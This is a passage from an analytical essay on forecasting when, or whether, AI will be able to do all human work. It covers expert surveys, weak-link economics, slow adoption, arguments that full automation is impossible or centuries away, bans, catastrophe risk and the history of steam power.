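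In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds that an industry now builds practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He thinks this approach is doomed if AI that learns like a person is close. That doesn't quite follow, since a company that expects such AI in five years can still profit from better spreadsheet skills until then. He calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and expects human-level AI within a decade or two, which is vaguer than his June dates but compatible with them.

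### Tasks that are hard for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines do best at things people find difficult, such as arithmetic, and worst at things a small child can do, such as picking up a toy. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so they feel easy to us even though they take an enormous amount of computation.

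Erdil applies the idea to cost. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and, as of early 2025, less than ten times faster at online research. AI's advantage shrinks as it moves on to tasks that the brain does efficiently. That could delay HLMI and FAOL, which depend on cost as well as quality.

Reading and writing are among the easier tasks for today's AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. They gave the models written examples of each task. In more than 60,000 evaluations, people with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits.

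| Quality of the result | Success rate, all models tested | Projection for leading models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Just good enough to use | 60% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate at the lowest standard rose from 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, a much smaller drop than METR found on software tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually at nearly everything in their data, with little sign of sudden jumps.

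On this trend, eliminating the last few percent of failures could take a long time. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it starts at 30% in late 2025, it falls to 1% between 2036 and 2039 and to 0.1% between 2043 and 2048. Full automation may not require such reliability, because managers don't accept everything that people produce either. But Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound on the pace of progress, since limits on computing power or slower invention could reduce it.

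They also chose tasks that suited language models. They kept only those where GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%, and left out purely physical work, so the models weren't tested on hands-on repairs. This helps explain why the models' best category was installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and their worst was law, at 49.8%.

Whole projects are much harder than single tasks. A freelancer has to work out what the client wants, combine many pieces of work and deliver something finished. AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects in April 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

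Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a similar failure when Claude Code tried to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page ran, but it had so many errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The article still gives a 50% chance that AI will succeed at this task on the first attempt by late 2027. People with short timelines would likewise expect AI to succeed at the freelance projects soon, since it has gone from failing to passing many other tests within a couple of years.

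80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure how well AI does messier work. Researchers have had models run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop with human staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The article lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

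In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person around 2030, even though they constantly have to deal with messy surroundings. The blogger argues that robots' software can already learn well enough, given more data and computing power, and that most of the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering. As evidence that good software can make up for limited hardware, the blogger cites two research systems from 2024, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, which learned chores such as hanging shirts or folding laundry from human demonstrations. But a robot that folds laundry in a laboratory may still fail in an unfamiliar house or cost more than a cleaner.

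In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel instead treats robotics as the most vivid example of AI's inability to learn like a person. If he is right, better hands and motors will not be enough, but a breakthrough in learning could advance AI in office work and physical work together.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses self-driving cars as a caution about how long the step from demonstration to general use can take. Driverless cars first completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in 2005. More than 20 years later, robot taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still do nearly all the driving.

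### When one task holds up the rest

Suppose every renovated house needs its wiring planned and installed, and an electrician spends a day on each task. She finishes one house every two days. If AI produces the plans instantly and for free, she finishes one every day. Her output has doubled, but further improvements to the planning software can't raise it again, because it now depends entirely on how fast she can install wires.

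Economists call tasks like the installation "weak links". How much they hold back a whole economy depends on how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and at σ = 1 or above, no single task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines do some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

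(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When s and σ are both 1/2, the formula gives a factor of 2, as in the electrician's case. At σ = 1/2, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 1/2. Cognitive work makes up about a third. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by half at σ = 1/2. At σ = 3/4, output would more than triple. The effect therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate from past data.

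Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. They let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and hence more automation. In their main case, machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950. In a faster case, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. They have revised the figures twice this year:

| Version | Extra output by 2040 | Extra output by 2060 | Yearly growth in 2040, faster case |
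|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% | Not included |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% | Nearly 10% |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The extra output is the gain over an economy that keeps growing at its initial rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the January figure for 2040 and argues that economists and AI optimists disagree largely because of how seriously economists take weak links.

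These forecasts are of output and don't give a date for full automation. Jones and Tonetti run each case in three versions. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people always keep about 3% of tasks. In the third, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the main case, output follows almost the same path in all three versions for the next 75 years. Economic growth over the coming decades could therefore be very weak evidence of whether full automation will ever happen.

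The results also rest on rough measurements. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. They call this step "heroic". The automated share came out at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that the share left to people has been falling by about 1.7% a year, which halves it every 41 years. In the faster case, it initially falls by 4% a year, a rate that would halve it every 17 years.

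Such a steady decline leaves out the possibility that one general-purpose machine learns thousands of tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation keeps taking the tasks at which people are least productive, an assumption they link to Moravec's paradox. They also fix the list of tasks, so new kinds of work count only as new ways of doing old ones. Their results are very sensitive to small changes. In their January draft, a one-time 25% increase in research productivity raised the extra output in 2040 from 4% to 22%.

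Bayesian Investor accepts the weak-links argument but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because once robots can do general labor, the limits on growth will be things like the supply of energy rather than people. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, but concedes that dementia care and professional sport might be exceptions.

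Those exceptions hardly matter for growth, but they could delay full automation, so very fast growth could begin years before machines can do all the work. The ESPAI definitions would probably exclude sport, but perhaps not dementia care.

Jones expects AI, even at a slow pace, to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But in the working paper version of his argument, he concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

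### From capability to adoption

Most people might still have jobs for decades even if AI becomes very capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public what would happen under "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as human work.

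Under this scenario, economists expected 55% of US adults to be in the labor force in 2050, compared with 62% today. The experts surveyed attributed about half of this decline, or some ten million jobs, to AI. The economists expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year, which is fast for a rich country but not unprecedented. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, so they were not dismissing the technology.

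The labor force includes people who are looking for work, so 55% participation could hide high unemployment. AI in the scenario also surpasses people at most tasks, which leaves some for them to do. Still, if participation is nearly nine-tenths of today's level 20 years after such machines arrive, adoption must be slow. Respondents explained their forecasts for the economy in general by citing the time firms take to adopt new technology, government policy, infrastructure shortages and the slow spread of earlier inventions. Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about capable AI's effect on the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

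People who expect a fast transition reply that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to reorganise work around them, whereas AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Patel has doubts about current models, but he expects AI that can learn on the job to spread quickly because every copy could share what the others had learned. An employer could then hire an AI much as it hires an experienced worker.

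Slow adoption could also delay the point at which AI is able to do all economically important work. AI companies need revenue from customers to buy more computing power, and AI may need years of experience in real jobs before it can do the hardest ones.

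## The case for a very long delay or never

Full automation could fail to arrive for several unrelated reasons. Some work may be beyond any machine, or machines may always cost more than people. Governments may forbid the technology, a catastrophe may end the research, or people may keep wanting other people to do certain jobs. Each obstacle needs its own probability, because evidence about one should change our estimates of the others very little. For instance, proof that machines can do everything a brain can wouldn't make a ban any less likely.

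The obstacles also differ in what they block, and the ESPAI survey tells respondents to ignore some of them:

| Obstacle | Does it block feasibility? | Never, or later? | Under ESPAI's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do some of the work | Yes | Never | Counts |
| Machines cost more than people | Yes, if the definition includes cost | Usually later | Running costs count, but a laboratory's unwillingness to build the machine does not |
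| People ban AI | A ban on research does, a ban on use does not | Later, unless the ban holds everywhere forever | A ban on use does not count. A ban on research counts for FAOL and is unclear for HLMI |
| A catastrophe ends research | Yes | Never if nobody recovers, otherwise later | Counts for FAOL but not for HLMI |
| People keep some work for people | Mostly no | Possibly never | Does not count where being human is the advantage |

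Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance that some work is impossible for machines and a 10% chance of a war that permanently ends AI research. Under the instructions for the HLMI question, she must ignore the war, so her probability of never should be 5%. For the FAOL question she may count both, so if she treats them as independent, she should answer 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had an instruction like the one for HLMI, so those who ticked "never" should not have been counting war.

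### Work that no machine can do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case for impossibility in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time were mostly writing programs that followed explicit logical rules. Dreyfus argued that these programs would fail because people don't think by following such rules. He held that the logical form we give our thoughts is only the end product of a small part of what the mind does. He was largely right about those programs, but today's AI learns from examples, so his argument doesn't show that it must fail too.

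Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a broader argument that covers any software anyone might ever write. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called it perhaps the strongest case ever made against human-level AI. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
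3. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.
5. The brain is a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is. They think even a crow's general intelligence is out of reach, and that getting around the fourth premise would take a bigger mathematical discovery than calculus.

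The usual reply is that brains are physical systems, so a machine could in principle do what they do. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He expects this within centuries, unless something such as a disaster prevents it. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to calculate its behavior, just as nobody can calculate the exact course of a turbulent fluid.

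Their second and third premises are easier to attack. An engineer can't predict the weather on a given day next year, but she can write a program that produces a realistic year of weather. Similarly, a machine that wires houses well doesn't have to predict what any particular electrician would do. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that a perfect model is impractical with today's mathematics, and that AGI may not need a perfect model. They do consider and reject ways of building AGI without emulating people. But companies already train neural networks to do skilled work without any predictive model of the brain, and it is hard to see why this approach must fail for the remaining jobs.

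The book also makes a testable prediction, in a section called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". The first edition came out at about the same time as ChatGPT. Chatbots still misunderstand people, but they converse well enough for many firms to use them. Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument unchanged in a revised edition in 2025.

If the argument is right, full automation will never be feasible, however much is spent on it. A forecaster can't rule that out, since there may be an obstacle nobody has identified yet. But AI has already learned many skills that people once thought it couldn't, which is a reason to give "never" a small probability.

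### Hanson's extrapolation

AI could eventually become able to do all work but take centuries to get there. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, reached that conclusion in 2012 by asking experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put his own area at 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and several colleagues roughly agreed. He kept collecting answers until 2017.

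If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the remaining wait in years is

20 × (1 − f) / f.

Applied to some of the answers, the formula gives:

| Field | Expert | Covered in 20 years | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 years |
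| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 years |

At the other extreme, two experts said that machines had matched or passed people 20 years earlier at constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling). Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

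AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's sample, or until 2392. By then, only half of the fields would have reached human level. Full automation requires AI to reach human level in every field that some job depends on, so a strict reading would imply a wait of thousands of years.

The result depends heavily on how experienced the respondents are. AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same question in its 2016 survey and got a median wait of 36 years from 2020. The median was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their field, 86 for those with at least ten, and 142 for those with at least twenty, though that last group had only eight people. Experienced researchers may expect longer waits because progress was slow early in their careers, or newcomers may overrate recent progress.

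The forecast wait, counted from the year of each survey, was 40 years in 2016 and 19 years in 2023. It shrank by 21 years in seven years, which should not happen if progress is steady. A different mix of respondents may explain some of the change, but 67% of the 2016 group also said that their field was speeding up.

Acceleration greatly shortens the estimates this method gives. A field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at a constant pace. If it covers twice as much ground in each 20-year period as in the one before, it needs about 68 more years, and if it covers four times as much, about 39.

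Progress at a constant pace could also require an implausible amount of computing power. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. If every further 5% took another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would take about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing power as researchers had in 2012. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) puts an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations on the useful computation that could have happened during evolution. Researchers would thus need at least a hundred billion times as much computation as evolution used to produce the brain. Someone could still defend Hanson by arguing that progress depends on new ideas, which more computing power can't supply, though much of the progress since 2012 came from scaling up.

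Erdil, who wrote that article for Epoch AI's newsletter, mainly criticizes Hanson for relying on extrapolation. He accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but thinks it fails for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. Cardie's answer illustrates the same problem. It implied that by 2026, language processing would have gone about a third of the way from its 1993 level to human ability. That is hard to reconcile with Mertens and colleagues' finding that leading models in 2025 had a success rate above 70% at the lowest quality standard.

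Erdil prefers to start from the brain, which shows that four things are enough for any cognitive task: about 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 10²⁴ operations of training (a human lifetime up to age 30), as much data as a person takes in, and a good enough learning algorithm. He thinks AI companies already have the first three for most tasks. He assumes that finding the algorithm takes somewhere between the computation people have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and the 10⁴⁵ that evolution used, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen factors, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

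His method can also produce a very long delay. If the computing power companies use each year grew fourfold annually until 2030 and then stopped growing, the running total would take about 12 more years to rise tenfold, and about 120 years after that to do so again. Each factor of ten adds about seven percentage points to the chance, so it would be only about a third by the 2160s. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because researchers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did. But it shows that someone can reject Hanson's straight line and still give some weight to dates after 2100.

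### When the machine costs more

Some tasks may be possible to automate but not worth the money. Erdil cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that in 2024, only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do were cost-effective to automate. The economist Daron Acemoglu used that figure to predict that AI would raise output by just 0.7% over ten years. Erdil calls this a reasonable forecast for a slightly better version of existing AI, but expects AI to learn many other tasks in that time.

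The cost of building a machine and the cost of running it affect a forecast differently. Suppose a small workshop pays someone $5,000 a year to inspect its products. A custom inspection system would cost $50,000 to build and $1,000 a year to run. At a saving of $4,000 a year, it would take twelve and a half years to pay for itself, so the owner will probably keep the inspector. If ten workshops split the cost of building the system, it would pay for itself in fifteen months.

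The inspector's job is already feasible to automate by ESPAI's standard, even though the system has not been adopted, because a leading laboratory could build one that costs less to run than her wage. If the running cost were $6,000, the job would not meet the standard until that cost fell below her wage. A survey with no cost condition would count the job as automatable in both cases.

Wages could also fall as machines improve, which would keep some people cheaper than machines for longer. But people need enough to live on, and the cost of computing has been falling for decades. High costs would prevent full automation forever only if machines stopped getting cheaper while some task still cost more to automate than a person needs to live on. Otherwise, high costs are a reason to expect the rarest and most awkward tasks to be automated later. General-purpose machines would shorten that delay,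 because a company could spread the cost of developing them over thousands of tasks.

### Bans and pauses

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

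Either measure would block feasibility, because machines can't become able to do all work if nobody is allowed to develop them. A law that requires a human doctor or judge would block only adoption. But a US law wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries, so on its own it would more likely delay full automation than prevent it.

Pauses by single companies have had much smaller effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the effects of such delays added up, postponing those capabilities by ten years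 would take well over a thousand of them.

A lasting ban would have to be worldwide, and the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that one could hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months.

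Stopping the most advanced AI research is easier than keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia makes most AI chips. Governments that agreed on a halt could therefore watch the chip supply, but keeping up such an agreement for centuries would be harder.

Suppose a worldwide ban has a 10% chance of collapsing in any decade. It then has a 35% chance of surviving a century and a 4% chance of surviving three centuries. Someone who expects a ban should therefore shift much of their probability to later dates and only a little to never.

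### Catastrophe

A nuclear war or a pandemic could end AI research. If it killed everyone, full automation would never happen. If it destroyed the chip industry but left survivors, they might rebuild the industry and still reach full automation, perhaps a century or more late.

The longer full automation takes, the greater the chance that such a disaster happens first. At an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 2% over 20 years and 18% over 200 years. A forecaster who expects long delays for other reasons should therefore give more weight to catastrophe.

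AI itself could be the cause. A system powerful enough to destroy civilisation might already be able to do every job, in which case the milestone would have come first. But a weaker system that helped someone make a biological weapon could end research before the milestone was reached.

### Work that people keep

Even if machines could do everything, people might not let them, because some customers would still pay for a human singer or priest. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate over AI and jobs describes optimists who expect the wealth AI creates to increase demand for such work and create many jobs. ESPAI's two milestones exclude such work, so demand for it could last forever without delaying either one.

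Jobs in which people direct and check machines are a harder case. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product the engineer can answer for. They argue that AI has sped up only the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They expect deciding and delivering to remain human work. They reason that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every firm can use it, so firms have to set themselves apart through higher-level decisions.

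They also note that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation has eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Other occupations, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped needing the service. This record covers machines that could each do a limited range of tasks, so it is weaker evidence about a machine that could learn a new task as quickly as a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about decisions has a similar weakness. If AI became better than people at decisions of every kind, people could not keep an advantage by moving to higher-level decisions, because AI would be better at those too. People would then remain decision-makers only because of law or preference. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying that even if the technical barriers disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Those choices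 would block the adoption of AI, but it would still be feasible for AI to do the work.

Automation also creates new jobs, such as testing AI systems. These jobs delay full automation in the "every task" sense only if machines can't do them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the tasks that people are paid for today.

### AI as a "normal technology"

In a guide to their view of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be gradual, even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They have repeatedly rejected the common reading that they are sceptics who think AI will never amount to much.

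AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk by Narayanan, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He also points to slow gains in reliability as a technical obstacle. His team found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and detecting their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

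Narayanan nonetheless says that economically transformative AI "is going to happen" over the next couple of decades. He agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, in the sense that existing models could transform the economy if everything around them changed. He expects people to stay in control for the foreseeable future, but says this may become impossible in the distant future. So his view is mostly a forecast of slow adoption, and someone who holds it could still expect machines to be able to do nearly all work fairly soon.

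Some of their claims are about what AI can do. Narayanan thinks AI is still very far from human creativity. He and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the outcome is unpredictable and people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If they are right, HLMI would be impossible under a very literal reading of its definition, since machines could match people at such tasks but never do better. A definition that only requires machines to do "at least as well" as people avoids this problem.

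*Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, reduces their view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies, and a choice not to hand over control even when doing so becomes tempting. Someone who rejects the prediction can still expect people to keep supervisory jobs, but only by relying on that choice. Competition would make the choice harder to maintain, because a firm that removed its human supervisors could work faster and more cheaply than one that kept them.

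### Who has put a number on never

Hardly any commonly cited forecasts give a separate probability for "never". Landgrebe and Smith come closest, since their "not ever" implies zero probability for every date. That is remarkably confident for an argument with several disputed premises. Hanson gives a range of centuries but no probabilities.

Other forecasters publish one probability for "late" and "never" combined. For example, the median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives late or never, and Lifland gives a 10% chance of the same for automated coding.

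People who expect slow change have less reason to publish a numerical forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* recounts that the team behind *AI 2027* has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline, because they think such detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, and because they don't claim to know what follows the next few decades. Published forecasts therefore probably underrepresent people who expect late dates. But not everyone who declines should be counted as predicting never, since Narayanan himself expects AI to transform the economy within a couple of decades.

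## What three centuries of powered machinery show

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine, which pumped water out of mines without muscle power. More than 300 years later, machines supply most of the force that the economy uses, but people still wire houses, pick strawberries and help patients out of bed. Machines do not yet do all physical work, though an onlooker in 1712 might have concluded that they would one day.

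Mental work could go the same way. If today's AI is as early a step in automating thinking as Newcomen's engine was in automating physical force, machines might do most of the world's thinking within a few decades and still leave some of it to people for centuries. Full automation would take even longer, because machines would also have to do the manual jobs that people still do after three centuries of engineering. The comparison is about feasibility as well as adoption, since for most of that time nobody could buy a machine to do those jobs at any price.

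Several writers have used the history of engines to think about AI. In *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, the economist David Deming compares AI in offices to steam power on farms. The forum post *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies* compares the computer to the steam engine, with few uses at first and many more after decades of better designs. Jason Crawford, who drew on this history in his newsletter, Roots of Progress, in October 2024, guesses that the transition to AI will take "decades". The claim that people will keep some work for centuries goes well beyond his.

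### From mines to farms

The dates below come from Crawford and Deming.

| Use of engines | When | Years after 1712 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping water out of mines | 1712 | 0 |
| Driving factories on a wide scale | After the 1760s | Over 50 |
| Ships and locomotives | Early 1800s | About 100 |
| First steam engines for plowing | 1830s | About 120 |
| A cheap tractor for many farm jobs | 1917 | 205 |
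| Most horses and mules gone from US farms | By 1960 | 248 |
| Picking delicate fruit | Still mostly by hand | Over 300 |

Crawford attributes the delays mostly to the engines themselves. Newcomen's piston moved back and forth, which suited a pump but could not turn a grindstone. Early on, the best way to run a factory with such an engine was to have it pump water upstream to feed a water wheel. The engine also filled a small shed and burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. According to DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, engines turned about 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900.

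For a long time engines increased the demand for horses. Railroads carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the stations. An 1860 agricultural census noted the "extraordinary increase" in the number of horses. Horses were still pulling a steam fire engine through Brooklyn in December 1922, according to Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*.

Farms took longest. Deming recounts that early steam machines for plowing and threshing weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost far more than small farmers could afford. In 1917 Henry Ford released the Fordson, a gasoline tractor that weighed a few thousand pounds and cost under $1,000. American farms still had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920. Between 1930 and 1960, that number fell from nearly 20 million to under 3 million, and farming's share of US employment fell from 20% to 6%.

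Developing a machine worth adopting took much longer than adopting it. By a test like ESPAI's, plowing without horses became feasible around 1917, some 205 years after Newcomen's engine, and adoption took about another forty years.

Electric motors existed in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factory production, because owners had to redesign whole factories around many small motors instead of one central shaft. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) quotes an estimate that technologies of this kind averaged 25 years of slow growth before they had large effects on productivity.

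### What factories left to people in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production while people who knew the old methods were still alive. His staff spent five years on the *Hand and Machine Labor* study. They found 672 pairs of producers in which one made a product by hand and the other made the same product with machines. One such product was 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. For each producer they listed every task, the time it took and whether an engine powered it.

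Statisticians of the day could not summarise so much detail. Atack, Margo and Rhode, in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), digitised the study and analysed 610 of the pairs, all in manufacturing:

| Tasks | Share |
|---|---|
| Hand tasks that disappeared | 4% |
| Hand tasks that kept the same content, often with an engine added | 67% |
| Hand tasks that factories split up or merged | 28% |
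| Factory tasks that were new | 33% |
| Factory tasks that used steam power | 44% |
| Factory tasks that used water power | 3% |

Machine production took about a seventh as long as hand production, but more than half of the factory tasks used no steam or water power. In the shoe factory, 80 of the 173 tasks used steam. Workers still sorted leather by eye and cut out the parts with knives and scissors.

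The tasks that did use steam still needed people, so these factories had automated very little by the standard of full automation. The study recorded at least one worker for every task. At the machine that trimmed surplus leather, a man held each unfinished shoe and turned it against a fast blade. The engine supplied the speed and force, but he had to guide the shoe by eye, and a small slip could ruin it.

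The machines created many of the new tasks. Engineers and firemen, who ran the steam engines, accounted for 15% of the new tasks, and supervising, inspecting and packing for about another 20%. Atack and colleagues calculate that new tasks took 16% of working time in the factories, while the tasks that disappeared had taken only 3% of the time in hand production. They conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labor.

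That comparison can mislead, because the 16% is a share of a total time only one-seventh as long. For the same quantity of shoes, the new tasks took roughly 2% of the time the whole job had taken by hand, slightly less than the discontinued tasks had taken. Manufacturing employment grew because factories made and sold much more.

The people who ran these factories also had to give the new tasks to workers, because an engine could not inspect a shoe. AI can already do some inspecting and supervising, so new tasks may protect workers less this time. But the study is weak evidence about the whole economy, because its staff did not choose firms at random and Atack and colleagues analysed only manufacturing, which leaves out work such as nursing.

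### Force without perception

The trimming machine suggests why so much manual work has survived. Deming explains that the main obstacle to growing grain was a lack of power, which engines supplied. Harvesting fruit takes precision, because someone has to see whether a strawberry is ripe and pick it without bruising it, and a stronger engine doesn't help with that. Computer vision might, and he notes that machines are starting to use it to harvest strawberries and blueberries.

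Schneider and Vipond (2023) draw a similar contrast in *The Past and Future of Work*. The main inventions of 1750 to 1850 replaced muscle and dexterity, as when spinning machines replaced hand spinners, whereas AI developers aim to replace cognition. Schneider and Vipond still think the earlier period may be the only precedent for what AI could do, because perhaps no later technology has displaced workers on such a scale.

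On this view, manual work has survived mostly because machines could not see or think. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how long machines that can do both will take to learn the same jobs. The view also gives some reason to expect manual and mental work to be automated at around the same time, since both depend on perception and judgment.

Someone who finds the analogy convincing can reasonably reply that people may be overlooking part of mental work, just as the onlooker in 1712 overlooked part of physical work. He thought force was the whole problem because, as Moravec's paradox suggests, he would hardly have counted seeing and grasping as part of a job. Patel suspects that the missing ability is learning on the job, and Narayanan points to reliability. There could be other missing abilities that nobody will notice until machines have done the easier thinking.

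### Whether the remaining tasks run out

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) puts the disagreement into mathematical form. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises exponentially. In one scenario complexity has no upper limit, and ever fewer tasks lie at each higher level. Of the tasks that people do today, the share they still do after t years is then

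e^(−λgt),

where g is the growth rate of the machines' level and λ measures how quickly tasks thin out as complexity rises. This share shrinks forever but never reaches zero. In other scenarios there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks that human brains can do. Machines then pass it at a definite date, after 20 years in the baseline version and five in the aggressive one.

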